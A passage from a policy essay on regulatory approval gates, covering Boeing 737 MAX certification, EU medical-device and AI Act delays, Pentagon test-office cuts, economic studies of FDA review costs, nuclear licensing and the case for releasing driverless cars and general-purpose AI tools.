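Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about systems that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must also approve each manufacturer employee who acts on its behalf, and the law bars managers from interfering with that work.

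The FAA certified the first version of the MAX, the MAX 8, about 13 months after it first flew. The next two versions took much longer to approve. The smaller MAX 7 first flew in March 2018, and FAA (2026) announced its approval on August 3, 2026, more than eight years later. This time the agency's own staff carried out or directly reviewed significant work on flight controls, safety assessments, crew alerts and human factors, the study of how people use equipment.

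The new law was only one cause of the delay. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also mentions technical problems, including a serious one with the engine anti-ice system, which could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the surrounding structure. Boeing had asked the FAA to exempt the MAX 7 from the relevant rules until it had a solution, but withdrew the request in January 2024. The FAA then required a redesigned system before it approved the aircraft, so part of the delay came from making the aircraft safer.

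The larger MAX 10 received its certificate on October 20, 2026, nearly a decade after Boeing unveiled it (Associated Press, *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max*, 2026). Ryan (2026), in *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*, describes it as the first commercial aircraft to meet the full requirements of the 2020 law. Congress had relaxed one of those requirements in 2022, letting Boeing keep the MAX's older crew-alerting design in return for safety changes across the fleet. The changes include a system for handling false readings from the kind of sensor that failed in both crashes. New 737s must have them from October 2027 and existing MAX aircraft by October 2029, almost eleven years after the first crash.

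The MAX 10 flew more than 2,000 hours in its test programme. By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a catastrophic failure would show only that such failures happen less than about once in 670 hours, while the target is once in a billion hours. Nearly all the confidence in the aircraft therefore has to come from analysis, so it matters a great deal who reviews that analysis. When flight testing ended in July 2026, only 32 percent of the system safety assessments were complete, according to Boeing's *737-10 completes final certification flight* (2026). The FAA approved the aircraft about three months later. Many of the remaining assessments may have been nearly finished, so the short interval doesn't prove haste, but reviewers under a deadline would have been busiest at the end.

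The FAA has also begun to delegate more again. It had taken over the final inspection of each new MAX in 2019 and of each new 787 in 2022. Value the Markets' *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets for flight* reports that Boeing regained the power to certify these jets for flight more than six years after the crashes. The inspections check whether Boeing built an aircraft correctly, not whether the design is safe. FAA inspectors remain in the factories.

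Boeing's next large airliner, the 777X, first flew in January 2020 and still has no certificate. Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* predicts another delay. The German article *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X* explains that the aircraft is waiting for approval of its General Electric engines, so Boeing cannot solve the problem alone.

### Europe's shortage of device assessors

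The European Union's gate for medical devices failed in the opposite way, by holding up too many products. It relies on private companies called notified bodies, which governments authorise to assess devices. A manufacturer chooses one and pays it.

The weakness of this system became clear in 2010, when French inspectors found that the company Poly Implant Prothèse had filled breast implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, had certified the company's quality system. The EU adopted a much stricter Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and applied it from May 2021. It required more clinical evidence, put more devices under outside review and made every notified body qualify again.

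In January 2023, the European Commission counted only 36 notified bodies with authority to assess devices under the EU's new medical device rules. By the previous October, manufacturers had submitted 8,120 applications and the notified bodies had issued 1,990 certificates, at most about 117 a month in the 17 months since the regulation took effect. At that rate, the 6,130 outstanding applications would have taken more than four years to clear. Nearly 23,000 certificates under the old rules were due to expire by May 2024, and many of their holders had not yet applied for new ones. An assessment commonly took 13 to 18 months.

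The EU dealt with the backlog by postponing the deadline. In March 2023, it allowed most older devices to stay on sale until December 2027 for higher-risk devices and December 2028 for lower-risk ones, provided their makers applied in time. The number of notified bodies has since grown to about 50. In December 2025, the Commission proposed simplifying the rules, partly by ending the fixed five-year life of certificates.

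Some companies left the market instead of waiting. In December 2022, the Reuters article *Medical device makers drop products as EU law sows chaos* reported that doctors feared losing products for small groups of patients, including catheters for newborns with heart defects. Nobody has a reliable count of how many devices the regulation removed. Most estimates come from surveys by manufacturers, who want lighter rules, and companies also drop old products for ordinary commercial reasons. But a device that sells a few hundred units a year may not earn enough to pay for an assessment, even if it is safe and has no substitute.

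The extension also let devices that had passed the weaker old rules stay on sale for years, while new and possibly better devices had to join the queue. An overloaded gate can therefore delay improvements without removing the products that prompted the stricter rules.

### The EU AI Act waits for its standards

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, adds another gate that depends on scarce expertise. It classes AI as high-risk in uses such as hiring and critical infrastructure, and in products that already need outside assessment, including many medical devices. Developers of these systems must manage risks, keep records, arrange human oversight and show that their systems are accurate and robust.

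The Act states these duties in general terms and leaves the details to technical standards. A company that follows an official standard is legally presumed to comply, while a company without one has to argue each point. In 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to deliver the standards by April 2025. The organisations missed that date, and the first draft, on quality management, reached public consultation only in October 2025.

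The EU then moved the deadlines for the high-risk duties as well.

| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now in force |
|---|---|---|
| AI in listed uses, such as hiring and critical infrastructure | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |

Postponement was defensible, because companies would otherwise have spent money complying with rules whose details might change. But in the meantime, developers can release more AI systems without meeting the new duties. Aviation's standard for machine learning is also late, but existing aviation rules still prevent approval until the applicant and the regulator agree on evidence, whereas hiring software often had no earlier validation gate.

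Even after 2027, most systems in the listed uses will get no outside check, because the Act lets developers assess these systems themselves. AI medical devices will go to the same notified bodies that assess other medical devices. Those bodies will need staff who understand both clinical evidence and machine learning while they are still assessing older devices ahead of the 2027 and 2028 deadlines.

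A shortage of suitable standards may also explain why few engineers in one survey said their systems had been certified. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people who had worked on autonomous systems or related software. Of the 41 who answered a question about certification, only 24 percent said their system had gone through it. Yet 45 percent of respondents across the survey described their applications as ones where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous.

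The figure is a weak guide to current practice. The researchers surveyed volunteers in 2019, and about 40 percent of them worked in the space industry, where many craft carry no people. Even with a random sample of 41, the margin of error would put the figure anywhere from about 14 to 39 percent. Only 12 percent of the autonomous components used machine learning. Some of the systems that respondents counted as certified had met only an internal company standard or a computer security guide. The researchers suggest that few systems had certificates partly because suitable standards did not yet exist, in which case many of the uncertified systems never had to pass a gate.

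### Cuts at the Pentagon's test office

A government can also weaken a gate by reducing its staff. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone outside the armed services would judge whether their weapons worked in realistic conditions. The office approves test plans for major weapons and reports the results to Congress. By law, a major programme can't move to full-scale production until the director has reported on its tests.

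In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation from 94 people to 46 and ended its use of contractors. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere in the department and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The office had been overseeing more than 200 programmes. If that number stayed the same, the workload would have risen from about two programmes per employee to more than four.

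The armed services still test their own weapons, but with fewer overseers. The service that tests a weapon also wants to buy it, a conflict of interest similar to that of Boeing's delegated staff. Losing overseers could matter most for AI, because fewer specialists know how to test it and the software changes between tests. Directive 3000.09 still requires realistic testing of autonomous weapons, but a smaller oversight office has less time to question whether a test was realistic.

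Nine months after the cuts, the United States was using Maven in the war on Iran. The cuts should not be blamed for the strike on the Minab school, because the outdated database entry was years old and a software test might not have revealed it. But an operational test could have measured how often reviewers catch such entries at the speed of a real campaign.

### Who pays the reviewer?

Governments can try to relieve these shortages in several ways, but each gives the reviewer or whoever supplies the review a new interest in the outcome.

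| Remedy | What it offers | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Fees from applicants to the regulator | Money for more reviewers | The agency depends on the industry it judges |
| Independent auditors | Expertise that the regulator lacks | The auditor wants the client to return |
| Liability for assessors | A reason to check carefully | The assessor pays for harm but not for delay |
| AI tools for reviewers | Faster reading and comparison | The tool's supplier may also sell the products under review |

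Fees paid to a regulator create less pressure than fees paid to a private assessor, because the applicant cannot take its business to another agency. The industry can still influence the terms, though. American drug companies, for example, negotiate review deadlines with the FDA as part of their fee agreements. Fees would have helped with the FAA's lack of specialists, but they would not have made Boeing disclose its simulator test.

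The best evidence on auditors comes from pollution control in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, where factories chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly selected group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had some of their readings checked again. These auditors were 80 percent less likely than those chosen by factories to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

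Europe could pay and assign notified bodies in this way, and governments could do the same with auditors of AI companies. This arrangement would be harder to run than in Gujarat, because a second team can repeat a smoke measurement in a day but might need months to repeat an implant assessment. Random assignment also works poorly if only two or three firms understand the product.

Liability gives assessors a reason to be careful even when their clients pay them. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable to women with faulty implants, although the company said the manufacturer had deceived it. But liability can drive assessors away. Suppose an assessor earns €100,000 for a review and faces a one in 1,000 chance of a €500 million judgment. The expected cost is €500,000, so the assessor would have to charge far more, obtain insurance or refuse the work. A cap on damages would keep more assessors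 in business but weaken their reason to be careful. American regulators are largely immune from liability. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled that crash victims could not sue the FAA for negligence in its spot checks of aircraft designs.

AI tools could help most with tedious but well-defined work. A program could compare the limits in a hazard assessment with those in the latest design whenever either changed, and could easily flag a jump from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The FAA could have run such a comparison only if Boeing had submitted both documents, so manufacturers would also need a duty to disclose them.

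General-purpose models are less dependable for judging whether an argument is sound. The FDA gave its staff an AI assistant called Elsa in June 2025, and employees told CNN the following month that it sometimes cited studies that did not exist. As with other automated checks, a regulator should avoid reviewing a product with the model it is built on. The regulator can also test a review tool by planting contradictions in old applications and counting how many the tool finds.

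## What gates cost in delay and lost benefits

Even a well-staffed, independent reviewer takes time, and people can be hurt while they wait for a product that would have protected them. Critics of approval systems argue that regulators give this harm too little weight. Economists have tested the argument mainly on drugs and medical devices, where they can use long records of sales and trials to estimate the harm from a delay.

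### Why regulators may prefer delay

Suppose a drug would save 5,000 lives a year and a regulator takes two years longer than necessary to approve it. About 10,000 people die as a result, but their families rarely learn that the drug could have saved them. If the regulator instead approves a drug that kills 100 people, reporters find the victims and legislators hold hearings. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore ask for more evidence even when the delay will kill more people than it saves.

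The history of American drug law fits this account. Around 1960, the sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly in Europe. Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, had refused to approve it, and President Kennedy gave her a medal, an honor officials rarely receive for approving a useful drug early. Congress then made the FDA's gate much stricter in 1962, even though the agency had kept thalidomide off the market under the old law, as Peltzman points out in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973).

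The harm from delay can become visible when the people harmed know who they are. In 1988, AIDS activists surrounded the FDA's headquarters to demand faster access to experimental drugs, and the agency later created quicker routes to approval. The people a safer car would save can't organise this way, because nobody knows in advance who will be in a crash.

Critics also point to the fixed cost of a review. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2023) cites industry estimates that FDA approval costs an average of $24 million for a moderate-risk device and $75 million for a high-risk one. A company that expects $1 billion in sales can absorb either sum, but one that expects $50 million may drop the product or never start work on it. Large, established companies may benefit from a strict gate because it keeps out competitors.

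*The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of EU rules, notes that longer assessments also shorten the period of patent-protected sales, since a patent runs from the day inventors file it. It adds that Europe restores the lost time for medicines but not for devices. It cites a 2026 model in which three extra years of protection for the highest-risk devices raised development aimed at Europe by about 13 percent.

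The best-known proponents of this case are economists who favour free markets. Milton Friedman brought Peltzman's research to a wide audience through a 1973 Newsweek column, according to *Spotlight* (1976), a profile in the libertarian magazine Reason. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), which reproduces the case made by FDAReview.org, goes further and argues that the FDA does more harm than good. It relies on comparing American drugs before and after 1962, the United States with other countries, and approved uses of drugs with the unapproved uses for which doctors may also prescribe them.

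### New drugs after 1962

The 1962 law required drug makers to prove that their drugs were effective as well as safe, and removed a 180-day limit on the FDA's review. Peltzman examined whether buyers gained more from avoiding ineffective drugs than they lost from having fewer new ones.

Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with a new chemical formula each year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. To estimate how much of the decline the law caused, Peltzman fitted a model to the years before it, using the size of the drug market, spending on doctors and the number of drugs already available. The model predicted about 41 new drugs a year without the law, so Peltzman attributed the whole decline to the law. Over roughly the same period, the American total fell from 1.13 times the British total to about half of it, which makes a worldwide shortage of ideas a less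 likely explanation.

Peltzman then estimated consumer surplus, the difference between what buyers were willing to pay for the new drugs and what they paid. This came to $51.9 million a year for each year's new drugs before the law and $9.9 million afterwards. If the $42 million difference continues indefinitely, it is worth $420 million at a 10 percent discount rate.

The law's benefit should appear as money that buyers no longer waste on useless drugs. Peltzman reasoned that if many drugs from before 1962 had been useless, doctors would have stopped prescribing them after a few years' experience. But those drugs averaged a market share of 8.3 percent after one year and the same after four. Peltzman therefore put the waste at only $0.4 million in a drug's first year and the law's net cost at $330 million to $400 million a year, equivalent to a tax of 5 to 10 percent on prescriptions.

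The weak point is the assumption that people learn from experience which drugs are useless. Many patients recover without treatment, so a doctor can prescribe a worthless drug for decades believing it works. The FDA reviewed the products it had approved before 1962, and by 1984 it had judged 1,051 of 3,443 ineffective. That count includes many combinations of older drugs, which Peltzman's main estimate leaves out, but it suggests that useless drugs were common and that sales figures did not reveal them.

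Peltzman also made a deliberately pessimistic estimate using the American Medical Association's evaluations of new drugs. By that estimate, the law prevented about $140 million of waste on each year's new drugs, still well below the benefits lost. The fall in new drugs is therefore much better established than the exact net cost. The paper does not cover drug safety, so its total leaves out the benefit of any disaster the law prevented.

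### Review deadlines and drug safety

In 1992, Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimates that faster access brought companies and patients a combined gain of $14 billion to $31 billion, or the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. The estimate is based on drug sales, review times and withdrawals.

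They compared this with a loss of at most 56,000 years of life from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. They called the figure an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the fee law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. In a related paper, Philipson and Sun valued the safety loss at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

The bound is less secure than it looks, because it relies on voluntary reports to the FDA from doctors, patients and companies, and many harmful events are never reported. The most important example is the painkiller Vioxx, sold from 1999 to 2004. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and colleagues estimated in *The Lancet* in 2005 that it had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even at the lower figure, an average loss of three and a half years of life per case would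 cancel the largest gain that Philipson and colleagues found.

That does not show that the fee law caused net harm. Without the law, the FDA might still have approved Vioxx somewhat later, in which case the law would be responsible only for the extra months of sales. Others at the FDA also disputed Graham's estimate. But Vioxx shows that one widely used product can determine the result of such a calculation, so an average over many approvals is a poor guide to the risk of the next one.

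Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, and colleagues examined whether deadlines lead the FDA to make worse decisions. They published their results in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2008 and revised them after the FDA found mistakes. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected figures for 1993 to 2005. Of 88 drugs approved shortly before a deadline, 15 percent later had a severe safety problem, meaning a withdrawal or the FDA's strongest warning, compared with 5 percent of 226 other drugs.

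These percentages correspond to about 13 and 11 drugs, a difference that chance alone would rarely produce. But haste may not be the cause, because a drug with confusing trial results could take reviewers until the deadline to assess and also turn out to be dangerous later. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the FDA could not reproduce the original figures, and that an FDA official said the vast majority of approvals come at or just before the deadline.

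Carpenter and others found a similar link in a 2012 follow-up study. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, corrected what they considered errors in its data, added other possible causes, and found that the link was "neither robust nor statistically significant". The evidence that deadlines make approvals less safe is therefore weak, although Nardinelli was an FDA economist and the agency's critics may want a more independent check. Even if deadlines do make approvals less safe, faster reviews could still prevent more deaths than they cause.

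Paying for faster reviews does not always work. In a working paper for the Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, Sun and Ferguson found that a similar fee law for medical devices did not appear to shorten reviews.

### Medical devices

Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first high-risk device of its kind spends 34 percent, or 7.2 months, longer in review than later competitors. This implies a review of about 28 months instead of 21. OrthoStreams' *What's the Real Reason for FDA Device Delays?* (2015) describes the sample as 847 approvals from 1977 to 2007, in 249 product categories.

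Stern found that the novelty of a technology explained little of the difference in review times. Reviews became meaningfully shorter after the FDA published objective guidelines for a type of device. Much of the delay therefore seems to come from working out what evidence to ask for. The first applicant has to wait while this happens, and later applicants benefit from the result.

According to Fierce Biotech's *Study: Device industry suffers from first-mover disadvantage*, Stern put the cost of the delay at $6.7 million, on top of the average $94 million needed to bring a high-risk device to market. Privately held companies with revenues below $500 million made 14 percent of the follow-on devices but only 7 percent of the pioneering ones. This fits the argument that gates favour large companies, although small ones may have other reasons to avoid new markets.

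Stern measured the cost of delay, but not whether the extra evidence was worth having. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) studied both the delay and the value of the evidence for coronary stents, small tubes that hold open a heart artery. For high-risk devices like these, Europe required proof of safety, while the FDA also required proof of effectiveness, often through a large randomised trial. Grennan and Town collected monthly prices and sales from US and European hospitals from 2004 to 2013.

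| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Stents available to the average doctor | 11 | 39 |
| Average date of entry for stents sold in both | 10 months later | 10 months earlier |
| Share of stents with a published trial | 85% (FDA-approved) | 20% (sold only in the EU) |
| Average number of patients in those trials | 1,313 | 280 |

European doctors had far more stents to choose from but knew less about them. When a stent already on sale in Europe was in an American trial, European doctors' use of it became steadier and increased over time. Use of stents that were not in American trials showed neither change. Grennan and Town conclude that European doctors were learning from the trials and valued what they learned.

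They then built a model of how doctors choose stents and how companies respond to longer trials. In the model, Europe would do best with trials 16 to 17 months longer than it required, which would raise the total benefit to patients and companies by about 4 to 6 percent. The gain shrinks by more than half if Europe can keep learning from American trials for free. American policy was statistically indistinguishable from the best policy in the model.

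Grennan and Town found that doctors learned almost nothing from everyday use of stents, partly because nobody systematically collected data linking each stent to its patients' results. In their model, if everyday use provided as much information as a trial at no extra cost, regulators could drop the additional trials altogether, and the total benefit would rise by up to 18 percent, worth about $576 million a year in the United States.

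Rogers studied a different change, in which the FDA moved established types of device into a less strictly regulated class. Some moved from Class III, which requires clinical trials, to Class II, which requires makers to show that their device is similar to one already on sale. Others moved from Class II to Class I, which mostly requires makers only to register with the agency. Rogers compared each type with similar types that kept their class.

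After devices moved from Class III to Class II, patent filings tripled and many more companies entered the market. Safety problems increased, but not by enough to rule out chance. After devices moved from Class II to Class I, patent filings rose by 40 percent, the prices of procedures using the devices fell by a quarter, and reports of harm decreased.

Liability probably explains that last result. At the time, FDA clearance generally protected makers of Class II devices from lawsuits over injuries, and moving a device to Class I removed that protection. Safety improved most at large companies, which cannot escape a big judgment by going bankrupt. In a later round of changes, when makers of Class II devices no longer had this protection, moving devices to Class I made no clear difference to safety. Lighter regulation therefore seems to have worked because the courts took over some of the FDA's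 role.

Rogers estimates the benefit at $53 million a year for each type of device moved to Class I, and up to $132 billion if the FDA moved every Class II type. The larger figure deserves little weight. A Cato Institute brief based on a version of the paper from nine months earlier put it at $55 billion. The FDA had also selected many of the types it moved because they had few reported problems, so the result may not hold for the remaining Class II types.

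### Where the studies disagree

Peltzman concluded that requiring proof of effectiveness cost Americans more than it was worth, while Grennan and Town found that the same kind of requirement was about right. They studied different products half a century apart, but a more specific reason for their disagreement is how much buyers learned from the evidence. Peltzman saw no sign that doctors used the approved drugs with more confidence, whereas Grennan and Town saw use of a stent grow as its trial progressed.

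The value of testing also depends on how uncertain people are to begin with. When Grennan and Town halved the uncertainty about new stents in their model, longer European trials brought almost no benefit. When they doubled it, the gain to patients rose to 12 percent or more. This helps reconcile their results with those of Rogers, who studied types of device that doctors had used for years.

None of these studies compares a gate with no gate. The stents in both markets had passed a safety check, drugs before 1962 had needed FDA approval, and Class I makers still faced lawsuits. The studies support lighter review for familiar products, clear guidelines for new ones, and data collection after release, but offer much less support for dropping basic safety checks on new and dangerous products.

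### Nuclear power

Nuclear power is the usual example of an industry that regulation made too expensive. Adjusted for inflation, American plants ordered in the late 1960s cost far less than those finished in the 1980s, and safety requirements multiplied in between. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, builders had to alter plants that were already half finished.

But licensing and safety rules explain only part of the increase. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction Call for a New Approach to Engineering Design* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) analyzes five decades of costs and attributes more than half of the rise from 1976 to 1987 to indirect costs, such as engineering services and the supervision of workers. The cost of the containment building, which keeps radiation in after an accident, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules.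 Workers at recent plants were up to 13 times less productive than the industry had expected.

The two categories overlap, because a new safety rule can force engineers to redraw plans while workers stand idle, so no study can give an exact percentage for regulation. The two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia suggest that the review itself was not the main problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed them in February 2012, after about four years of review. The owners then took twelve years to finish them, at more than twice the planned cost. They had started building with an incomplete design, and their main contractor went bankrupt.

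The small reactor company NuScale had a clearer problem with the gate. It applied for certification of a 50-megawatt design at the end of 2016 and received it in January 2023, by which time it planned to sell a 77-megawatt version that needed another review. In the terms used for driverless cars, *C* had run out before *R*. However, NuScale's first project collapsed later that year because its expected cost had risen from $5.3 billion to $9.3 billion, largely due to more expensive materials and higher interest rates.

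On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to decide on any new reactor within 18 months and on continued operation of an existing one within a year. To enforce the deadlines, it capped the hourly fees the commission can charge an applicant. It also directed the NRC to reconsider its radiation limits and to finish rewriting its regulations by November 2026.

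Reviews have become faster, though not only because of the order. The NRC approved NuScale's larger design six days after the president signed the order, so the new deadlines did not speed up that review. TerraPower applied in March 2024 to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Wyoming. The NRC had planned a 27-month review, but its staff finished the safety evaluation in about 18 months, in December 2025, and the commission granted the permit in March 2026. Congress had already passed a law in 2024 to speed up such reviews.

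It is too early to tell whether faster reviews miss more faults, because TerraPower's reactor is not running and still needs a separate operating licence. The reviewers also face pressures other than the deadlines. In June 2025, the president dismissed one of the NRC's commissioners, Christopher Hanson, without giving a public reason. The dismissal may make the remaining commissioners less willing to delay a project that the government wants.

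### Releasing driverless cars early

The best-known estimate of the harm from delaying AI in cars comes from Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) documents a model that projects road deaths based on how much people drive, how quickly they adopt automated cars and how fast those cars improve. Their companion report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares releasing the cars when they are 10 percent safer than the average human driver with waiting until they are 75 or 90 percent safer.

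They ran the comparison under 500 sets of assumptions. According to the passages quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives*, early release saved more lives over 30 years in every case they explored, and in some cases over half a million more. Over 15 years, it was still better under nearly all conditions. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* quotes Kalra calling the wait for flawless cars "a clear example of the perfect being the enemy of the good".

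Most of these lives would be saved only once automated cars were both common and much safer than human drivers. About 35,200 people died on American roads in 2015. If automated cars did 5 percent of the driving and were 10 percent safer, they would prevent only about 176 deaths a year. If they did half the driving and were 90 percent safer, they would prevent nearly 16,000. The large totals therefore depend on the assumption that early release makes the cars safer and more widely used sooner, because companies learn from real traffic and people get used to the cars.

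That is plausible, but companies can also learn from supervised driving and simulation. If cars would improve almost as fast without early release, far fewer people would die because of the delay. Early crashes could even slow adoption. After the dragging incident in San Francisco, Cruise grounded its whole fleet and never recovered. The model also leaves out sudden disasters. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They’re Perfected, Report Says* notes that the model does not account for hackers turning the cars into weapons.

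The comparison also assumes that someone can tell when a car is 10 percent safer. Showing a 10 percent lower death rate would take about 51 billion miles of driving, by the formula Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo's fleet was driving half a million miles a day in early 2026, and at that rate it would need some 280 years. Kalra told Transport Topics that "no one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety". A regulator trying to follow the early-release policy will therefore sometimes approve a car more dangerous than a human driver.

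The advice is still useful where the evidence is strong. Waymo's record on city streets shows around 80 percent fewer injury crashes, so a regulator does not need to decide whether 10 percent is enough. The harder cases are new companies, new kinds of road and major software updates, where the car might be much safer than a human driver or might have a serious fault that nobody has found.

### A worked decision

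This example uses invented numbers to show what such a case depends on. Suppose that a new driverless service would prevent 45 serious injuries a year, somewhat more than Waymo's own figures imply for a fleet of its present size. Suppose also that there is a 5 percent chance that the software has a hidden fault that would cause 2,000 serious injuries in the first year of service, and that another year of testing would have a 50 percent chance of finding the fault if it exists.

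Waiting would allow 45 injuries that the service would have prevented. It would avert 50 injuries on average, because there is a 5 percent chance of a fault that would cause 2,000 injuries and a 50 percent chance that testing would find it. The regulator should therefore wait, but the margin is small. If the chance of a fault were 4 percent, or if testing had a 40 percent chance of finding it, waiting would avert only 40 injuries and the regulator should approve the service immediately. Nobody can estimate such chances precisely enough to tell these cases apart.

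The calculation assumes that a faulty service runs for the whole year. If the harm builds up evenly and someone withdraws the cars sooner, waiting prevents less harm.

| Time until withdrawal | Injuries if there is a fault | Injuries averted by waiting, on average | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2,000 | 50 | Wait, by 5 injuries |
| 9 months | 1,500 | 37.5 | Release, by 7.5 |
| 3 months | 500 | 12.5 | Release, by 32.5 |
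| 1 week | 38 | 1 | Release, by 44 |

With these numbers, release is the better choice if withdrawal comes within just under 11 months, so even slow monitoring is enough. Withdrawal does not help if the harm comes all at once. An attacker who took control of every car, or a fault that disabled the brakes on a certain date, could cause all 2,000 injuries before anyone reacted. In either case, the first row applies however good the monitoring is.

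A limited release can be better than either choice. Suppose the regulator allows a tenth of the planned fleet for a year while testing continues. The smaller service prevents 4.5 injuries. If it has the fault and nobody stops it, it causes 200 injuries, or 10 on average given the 5 percent chance of a fault. The limited release therefore causes 5.5 more injuries than it prevents, on average. It offsets these if driving on the road raises the chance of finding the fault from 50 percent to about 56 percent. If the chance rises to 75 percent, the limited release prevents about 20 more injuries than waiting.

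The comparison treats an injury the service causes as equal to one it fails to prevent. Many people would disagree, particularly when the victim is a pedestrian who never chose to take part. If the regulator counted each injury the software caused twice, waiting would be worth 100 injuries instead of 50, and release would be the better choice only if the service were withdrawn within about five months.

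### From drugs and devices to fleets of software

Fleet-wide faults have a precedent in medicine. Every Vioxx tablet contained the same molecule, just as every car in a fleet can run the same software. Such faults differ in how quickly people can notice and stop the harm. Vioxx stayed on sale for five years because heart attacks are common among older patients and doctors could not tell which ones the drug had caused. A driverless car that enters a closed lane attracts attention the same day, but a software fault that slightly raises the rate of ordinary crashes is harder to notice, as the harm from Vioxx was.

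Frequent updates weaken the case for long trials. A stent stays the same after approval, so a trial that takes an extra 16 months can guide doctors for years. When Grennan and Town cut the precision of trials to a fifth in their model, extra testing was hardly worth doing. Extra testing should also be worth less when its evidence goes out of date quickly, as it can for software that changes every week.

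The total delay from a gate also grows with the number of times a product has to pass it. Rogers cites an average delay of ten months for a Class II device, which a maker can tolerate once every few years but not for every weekly release. Repeated delay is a strong argument for change plans, but a weaker one against the first review, when uncertainty is greatest and the company has no track record.

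Stern's result probably carries over well to AI. FDAnews' *Regulatory Uncertainty Slows Approvals of Novel Devices* quotes Stern's explanation that drugs are "a relatively homogeneous category of products" that have been regulated for decades, while devices vary much more. AI systems vary even more than devices, and aviation has yet to publish its standard for machine learning. Clear rules about what evidence to collect could shorten reviews without lowering the safety standard, though regulators would have to update those rules as the technology changed.

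The economic estimates apply less well to products that endanger people who do not buy them. Peltzman, and Grennan and Town, measured benefits through the choices of doctors and patients, who have some reason to weigh the risks. A passenger choosing a robotaxi considers the price and length of the trip, but has little reason to consider the risk to a construction worker. Sales figures would therefore overstate the value of a dangerous service. They would also understate the value of a safe one, because many of the people it protects are pedestrians and other drivers who never pay for a ride.

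Liability could correct some of this, as it seems to have done for Class I devices. A robotaxi operator owns its cars, keeps detailed records and can expect a lawsuit after a serious crash. But Rogers found the largest safety improvements among companies with a lot to lose. A small operator facing 2,000 injury claims would go bankrupt long before paying them all, so the threat of further claims would give it little extra reason to be careful. A regulator relying on lawsuits instead of a long review would need to require enough insurance to cover a fault in the whole fleet. California's $5 million requirement for testing would provide $2,500 for each of the 2,000 claimants.

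## General-purpose AI agents and gates without a fixed operating domain

A regulator can estimate how much insurance a robotaxi fleet needs because it knows what the cars do and where they drive. General-purpose AI models have no fixed task or setting. Organisations can use the same model to draft letters to patients, write software or, as in Maven, process intelligence about military targets. Many models now work as agents, carrying out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser.

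Testers use an operating domain to decide what to test. The DMV can ask Waymo about construction zones because a freeway taxi will encounter them. The developer of a general-purpose model can't list in advance the situations to test, because customers choose the tasks and often think of new ones after release. A customer can also widen the domain without changing the model, for example by connecting it to a system that orders drugs. A robotaxi company needs new approval before adding a type of road, but a hospital may not need outside approval to make such a connection.

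### How these models enter regulated work

American law classes software as a medical device according to its intended use, so a company needs the FDA's authorisation to sell a program for finding strokes, but not to sell a general chatbot, even if doctors ask it about strokes. The law also exempts some software that advises clinicians, provided they can check the basis of its advice themselves. General-purpose models therefore tend to enter medicine as assistants to licensed professionals, who act as the gate.

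In 2023, hospitals began using OpenAI's GPT-4 to draft replies to patients. Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages*, asked cancer doctors to assess drafts GPT-4 wrote for simulated patients. The doctors judged that about 7 percent of the drafts could have caused severe harm if sent unedited, and 0.6 percent could have caused a death. So the safety of this use depends on how carefully busy doctors read the drafts.

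*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) reports more encouraging results from a trial covering 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, Kenya. In some visits, an OpenAI model checked the clinician's notes and warned of possible mistakes. Clinicians with this help made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. OpenAI helped run the study, so an independent repeat would be valuable. The result supports using the model to check clinicians' work in clinics like these, but it does not show what would happen if the model prescribed drugs by itself.

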